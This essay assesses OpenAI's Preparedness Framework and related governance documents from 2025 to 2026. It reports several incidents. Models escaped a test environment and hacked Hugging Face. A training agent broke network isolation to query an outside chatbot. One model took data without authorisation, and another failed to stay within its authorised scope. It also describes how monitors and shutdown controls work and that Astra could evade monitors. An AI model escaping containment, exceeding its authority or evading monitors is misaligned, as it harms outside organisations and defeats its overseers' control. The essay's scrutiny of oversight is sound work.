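- Apollo Research scored its ability to sabotage AI research at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. It found little covert deception but warned that the gain may weaken safety arguments based on a model's inability to do harm.

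OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, yet it treated the lack of evidence for long-range autonomy as a reason not to require safeguards. The two abilities overlap. A model can qualify as High by automating whole attacks, and it has long-range autonomy if it can carry out such an attack without human direction. OpenAI said it could not rule out the first, which makes it hard to be confident that the model lacks the second.

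Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as writing that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. OpenAI faced a similar incentive with GPT-5.3-Codex, since a finding of long-range autonomy would have required safeguards that it didn't have ready. That doesn't show that OpenAI judged the model dishonestly. Its monitoring also suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave, so even if OpenAI broke its own rule, the danger may have been small.

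OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with the law. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling has followed. OpenAI promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework, which would settle the question in its favour for later models. Calvin complained that OpenAI should have changed the text before the release.

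The defence soon became harder to make. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI said it was conducting a review but did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the models' risk level.

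That month OpenAI also described an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. The model had behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to it, strengthened its safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. Even on OpenAI's reading, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model that has this kind of autonomy and is also High in cybersecurity.

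### Which promises are legally binding

In February, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that California's law required OpenAI to follow. In May, OpenAI named its new Frontier Governance Framework as the one that applies under that law. The new document also publicly summarizes the safety framework that OpenAI maintains for the European code. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

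| Matter | Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Most dangerous cyber level | Critical, with a halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Tier 3, defined in nearly the same words, with no halt |
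| Misalignment during internal use | Safeguards required at High in cybersecurity, subject to the dispute over autonomy | No specific trigger, and internal use covered only "in some cases" |
| Changes to the document | SAG recommends, leadership decides | Material changes go to two boards or their committees for oversight, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days |

The newer document is stricter in some ways. It covers smaller disasters, and OpenAI must publish its reasons for a material change. OpenAI also commits to assessing the document at least once a year and to reporting serious incidents to the authorities where the law requires it. But the newer document doesn't include the sentence the Midas Project relied on. A similar complaint about a model released today would have to rest on the general rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI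 largely decides what is acceptable.

Anthropic had done something similar before California's law took effect, publishing a separate compliance document while its more detailed policy remained voluntary. Gallagher criticises this arrangement because only the vague commitments are binding. If the law punishes companies for breaking promises but requires few specific ones, a careful lawyer will advise them to promise less. Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, as in accounting. Dean Ball, whom she cites for the opposing view, argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards, so the law's flexibility may be a strength.

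Some promises appear only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the halt at Critical and the public notice OpenAI must give before using the clause on rivals. These promises are therefore probably not enforceable as part of its California framework, but they may still have some legal weight. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on releases, and a false statement about whether OpenAI follows either document could be misleading.

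California also has powers that don't depend on SB 53. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the California Attorney General's Office said it had secured concessions to ensure that the company would prioritise safety (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). After the Hugging Face attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. The company replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

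Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. His office says this created a public nuisance and violated a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The allegations centre on the July attack, not on GPT-5.3-Codex. But the claim that OpenAI misled the public could make its voluntary safety promises relevant in court, whichever document they appear in.

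## What OpenAI did when models reached the levels

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. It designated its first Critical model on 1 September 2026. Bonta's lawsuit centres on the summer of 2026, about a year after OpenAI began applying the 2025 version to dangerous models.

### The first High models

In biology, the framework worked much as intended. OpenAI warned in February 2025 that its models were close to High. It later said that in June it had explained how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests, working with outside experts and adding security controls. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

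OpenAI didn't wait for proof before rating this model High, though the critics had reason to expect it to do so late. A sceptic could still ask whether o3, released three months earlier with only a warning, should have been rated High too.

OpenAI also had advance warning that its models were approaching the cybersecurity threshold. It reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It was therefore planning as though every new model could reach High. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI again applied the High rating because it couldn't rule out that the model had the capability.

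For customers, OpenAI trained its models to refuse dangerous requests, used software to block such requests, and later investigated suspicious accounts. OpenAI wrote in September that it had strengthened these protections with each launch since February. The legal dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerns its use by OpenAI's own staff, and the company's most serious failure, five months later, also happened internally.

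### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. In its public notice, OpenAI (2026) named the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser, and METR and the safety group Redwood Research as outside reviewers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the main model was a research system, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release.

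Nobody was monitoring the model. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and left out some other research that used tools.

It is unclear which rule in the 2025 version OpenAI broke, if any. The duties for High begin at release or large-scale internal use, and a research model taking a test may count as neither. OpenAI later tested the safeguards used on its released products against the events of July and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. It had not applied those safeguards to the research model, which had never gone through the safety work for a public release.

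The incident also involved abilities that OpenAI had moved to the Research Categories. The models worked without direction for a long time and got around the company's controls, behaviors that come close to OpenAI's definitions of long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. Critics had warned in 2025 that models might cause harm through such abilities before OpenAI set any thresholds for them. However, the harm was far below what the framework calls severe, and a threshold might not have helped. OpenAI misjudged this model's abilities, so it might also have rated the model below an autonomy threshold. A rule to monitor every frontier model whenever it uses tools would have been more useful, because it doesn't depend on rating the model correctly.

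OpenAI has also disclosed that a model in training took data from a government statistics site without authorisation. California alleges far more incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet ruled on that claim.

### Whether OpenAI halted work on Astra

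Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI tested it over a few days in early August and concluded on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day, before it was sure whether Astra had that capability.

The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt all further development of a model that reaches Critical, but on 7 August OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, "as required" by the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework's commitment as a pause in development, which is closer to the framework's wording.

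The partial pause on Astra is easy to confuse with the other stoppages that summer and autumn. Several involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave | When work resumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | Workload by workload, after checks |
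| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hardening its research systems after the incident | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | More evidence of alignment, and stricter security | 28 August |
| Work on Astra below the new security requirements | Possible Critical cyber capability | Workload by workload, with many still paused on 18 August |
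| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A breach of network isolation on 20 September | 1 October |

OpenAI did not completely halt Astra's development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote on 18 August that it was still doing smaller-scale training and that some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements. Some coverage did not make this clear. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), for example, carried a caption that OpenAI "halts frontier training".

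Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on when Astra "reached" Critical. OpenAI designated the model on 1 September, after putting new requirements in place. On a narrow reading, the duty to halt therefore never applied. But OpenAI had twice treated a model as High only because it couldn't rule that level out. Under the same practice, Astra would have counted as Critical on 7 August, and all work on it should have stopped until OpenAI had specified a standard. OpenAI applied only part of the duty, responding to its doubts about Astra with stricter controls but not halting work.

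OpenAI could also answer that it specified the controls on 7 August, so any halt would have ended the same day.

The partial pause was stricter than the written halt in one respect, because each paused piece of work had to meet the new requirements before resuming. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, which makes more sense than a halt that would stop safety research too. Many security engineers would probably prefer this approach, since a model in a well-isolated environment is much less dangerous than the same model with network access. The drawback is that only OpenAI knows which work met its requirements, whereas outsiders could easily have checked a complete halt.

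### What counted as a Critical standard

OpenAI had no Critical standard in April 2025, and it published one in pieces while it was preparing Astra for release.

On 7 August OpenAI listed types of control, such as isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. On 18 August it explained how the monitoring worked. Detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

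Only on 1 September, the day it designated Astra as Critical, did OpenAI set out publicly what safeguards at that level had to achieve. They must cover two routes to harm:

- **Misuse:** safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets.
- **Misalignment:** the model must meet a very high standard of alignment, and other safeguards must quickly detect and contain any harmful action it takes on its own. This applies during development as well as after release.

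OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company may have settled the standard internally earlier, since it restarted the large training run on 28 August under what it called new safety and security requirements. But the public learned of the standard only when OpenAI already believed Astra had met it. Mowshowitz had argued in 2025 that a developer has to prepare before a model reaches Critical, and this sequence supports his argument.

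OpenAI didn't write the standard until a model needed it. There is a case for waiting, since a standard written in 2025 might have relied on isolating dangerous models, and the Hugging Face incident showed that isolation could fail. But OpenAI could have written a standard early and revised it after the incident.

The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen published solutions, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in browser software that researchers had disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and it discovered and used two unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it broke into both a hardened operating system and the browser.

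The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is more mixed.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused harmful cyber requests written as jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked surrounding security systems when set very hard hacking tasks | 56% of tests | Never |
| Serious flags for misaligned behaviour in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

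The first row shows a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. OpenAI also has other safeguards, including classifiers that watch for abuse, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It didn't publish the share of attempts that get past all the safeguards together, or the share it would accept, so "robustly prevent" has the same weakness as "sufficiently minimize".

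OpenAI designed the second test around the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident. Astra's perfect result is good evidence that it wouldn't repeat that failure, but weaker evidence about other kinds of failure, especially since OpenAI had emphasized respecting security restrictions when training Astra.

OpenAI acknowledged on the day of release that Astra could evade monitors when told to. This ability raises the most serious doubt about the misalignment standard, because OpenAI had described monitoring as a second safeguard in case alignment failed, and a badly aligned model is the most likely to try to evade it.

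### The update that OpenAI had expected to make first

OpenAI did not update the framework before one of its models reached Critical. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to do so, though it did not promise to, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* called the policy "a living document". OpenAI then had almost 16 months to update it before the announcement about Astra.

OpenAI used some of that time to write the Frontier Governance Framework for regulators. In that document, published in May 2026, the company again said it would continue to "use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It also had warning that cyber capabilities were rising quickly. It announced that it couldn't rule out Critical only six months after its first High model in cybersecurity.

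OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, eleven days after that announcement. It wanted an approach that went "beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and brought monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. Constantin describes the existing document as dating mostly from December 2023, which overlooks how much of it OpenAI changed in April 2025. The problem was that the 2025 version was built largely around the decision to release a model, and OpenAI had since learned how dangerous a model could be during research.

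It is also unclear who was responsible for preparing an update. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. These conflicting accounts support few conclusions about the delay, but OpenAI would have done well to make clear who was in charge when it was about to apply its highest risk rating for the first time.

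There was no sign of a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. On 28 September OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework for its new training practices, and its safety news page lists no new version between 7 October and 9 November. Astra therefore went on sale under a version that OpenAI had publicly called inadequate. OpenAI had added stricter practices, but without a new version, outsiders can't tell which of them it has committed to and which it only follows for now.

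### The September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's release, the new controls failed in a smaller way when an agent in training got past the network isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The work stopped about two and a half hours after that.

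Detection met the 30-minute target OpenAI had set in August. OpenAI's rule for highest-priority alerts was that teams should pause the work within 30 minutes unless they could show the alert was false. If this was such an alert, the response appears to have been too slow. OpenAI has since built Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That would help if the delay came from the shutdown itself, but it won't speed up the decision to shut down.

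OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of protection. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, counts this as an 11-day stop. A query to a chatbot did little harm in itself, so OpenAI could have fixed the fault and carried on if it had cared only about its schedule.

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model that it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI continued to release other models, including GPT-6.1 Terra in October and GPT-6 Cyber in November.

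The 2025 version does not specify how often a model may exceed its authority before OpenAI must keep it off the market. OpenAI seems to have made that decision using the discretion that critics had objected to, and it chose the more cautious option. If it had made the opposite decision after the same tests, the framework would have given outsiders little basis for complaint.

### Whether the requirements gave way to the schedule

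The pauses are the best evidence against the view that OpenAI always changes its rules to suit its launches. Fortune reported that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. The company wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. These are OpenAI's own statements, and it gave no figures. But idle training time is expensive for any frontier developer, and OpenAI had little reason to invent a delay that its competitors would welcome.

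Critics can answer that most of the delay affected future models. The large training run that OpenAI held until 28 August was for later versions of Astra, while Astra itself went on sale less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI hasn't published the release date it originally planned for Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards delayed the launch by months or whether OpenAI finished them by the planned date.

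The pauses are also harder to interpret because OpenAI acted after a public security failure, while California was investigating and other companies were watching. A pause under such pressure is weaker evidence of the framework's influence than one nobody had demanded. OpenAI's accounts of its motives also differed slightly. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and in September it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. Both can be true, since the test results for Astra came in the same few weeks, but it is impossible to separate the framework's effect from the incident's.

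The framework probably mattered most on 7 August. Astra hadn't attacked anyone, and OpenAI could have waited for more tests before saying anything. The Critical definition gave OpenAI a reason to announce early and tighten its controls at once. The 2023 definition would have made it much easier to keep quiet, because it was almost impossible for a model to meet that definition by finding flaws.

OpenAI has also suggested that competition might make such restraint harder to repeat. In a post on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Shared thresholds would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals. In its September policy proposals, OpenAI had called for international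 agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop". The request is sensible, but it also suggests that OpenAI sees a disadvantage in being careful alone.

### Safety cases and the statement of November

OpenAI's clearest change since the incident has been to move its safety checks earlier. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to operate, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet match the rigour of those industries, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable, and it called safety cases an "aspirational north star".

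Under the new proposal, researchers would have to argue that a model is safe while they are still training it. The Safeguards Report in the 2025 version is similar, but OpenAI normally needs one only before it deploys a High model. The proposal would have covered the kind of research model that attacked Hugging Face.

On 18 November, OpenAI described the whole system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The system divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account, and comparing it with the 2025 version shows where OpenAI has added protection.

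| Stage | Main protections in November 2026 | What triggers protection in the 2025 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | High for security against theft; Critical for safeguards during development |
| Use by staff, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | High in cybersecurity, for large-scale use |
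| Release to customers | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse | High |

OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, because it doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm during research. It gave three reasons for being stricter at this stage. The models haven't finished their safety training. Researchers also use them on a scale that customers rarely do, such as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a famous problem in mathematics. And models take a huge number of actions in training that no person looks at individually.

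Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. The company calls moving a model out of isolation a major change in risk. It monitors all use of frontier models at this stage, including programming by staff. This goes well beyond the safeguards it had for GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

According to the statement, OpenAI also investigates any breach of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it when it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. If the evidence for safety is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release. IT之家 reports that the company acknowledged its new measures would slow releases.

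These protections are better than the 2025 version requires, and several address weaknesses that critics identified. But they are harder to enforce than a framework would be, because OpenAI only describes what it currently does, gives few thresholds, and says the advisory group "may" review decisions at each stage, without requiring it to. The November statement doesn't replace the framework, so the April 2025 rules for High and Critical still apply.

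Two days before the statement, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would place assessors inside the company to examine some of its safety claims. METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, one on alignment and one on monitoring. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and the research company Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

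Altman had promised in September that such assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

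Apollo's terms reveal the most about what the public will learn. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells them something they can't verify independently, they may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
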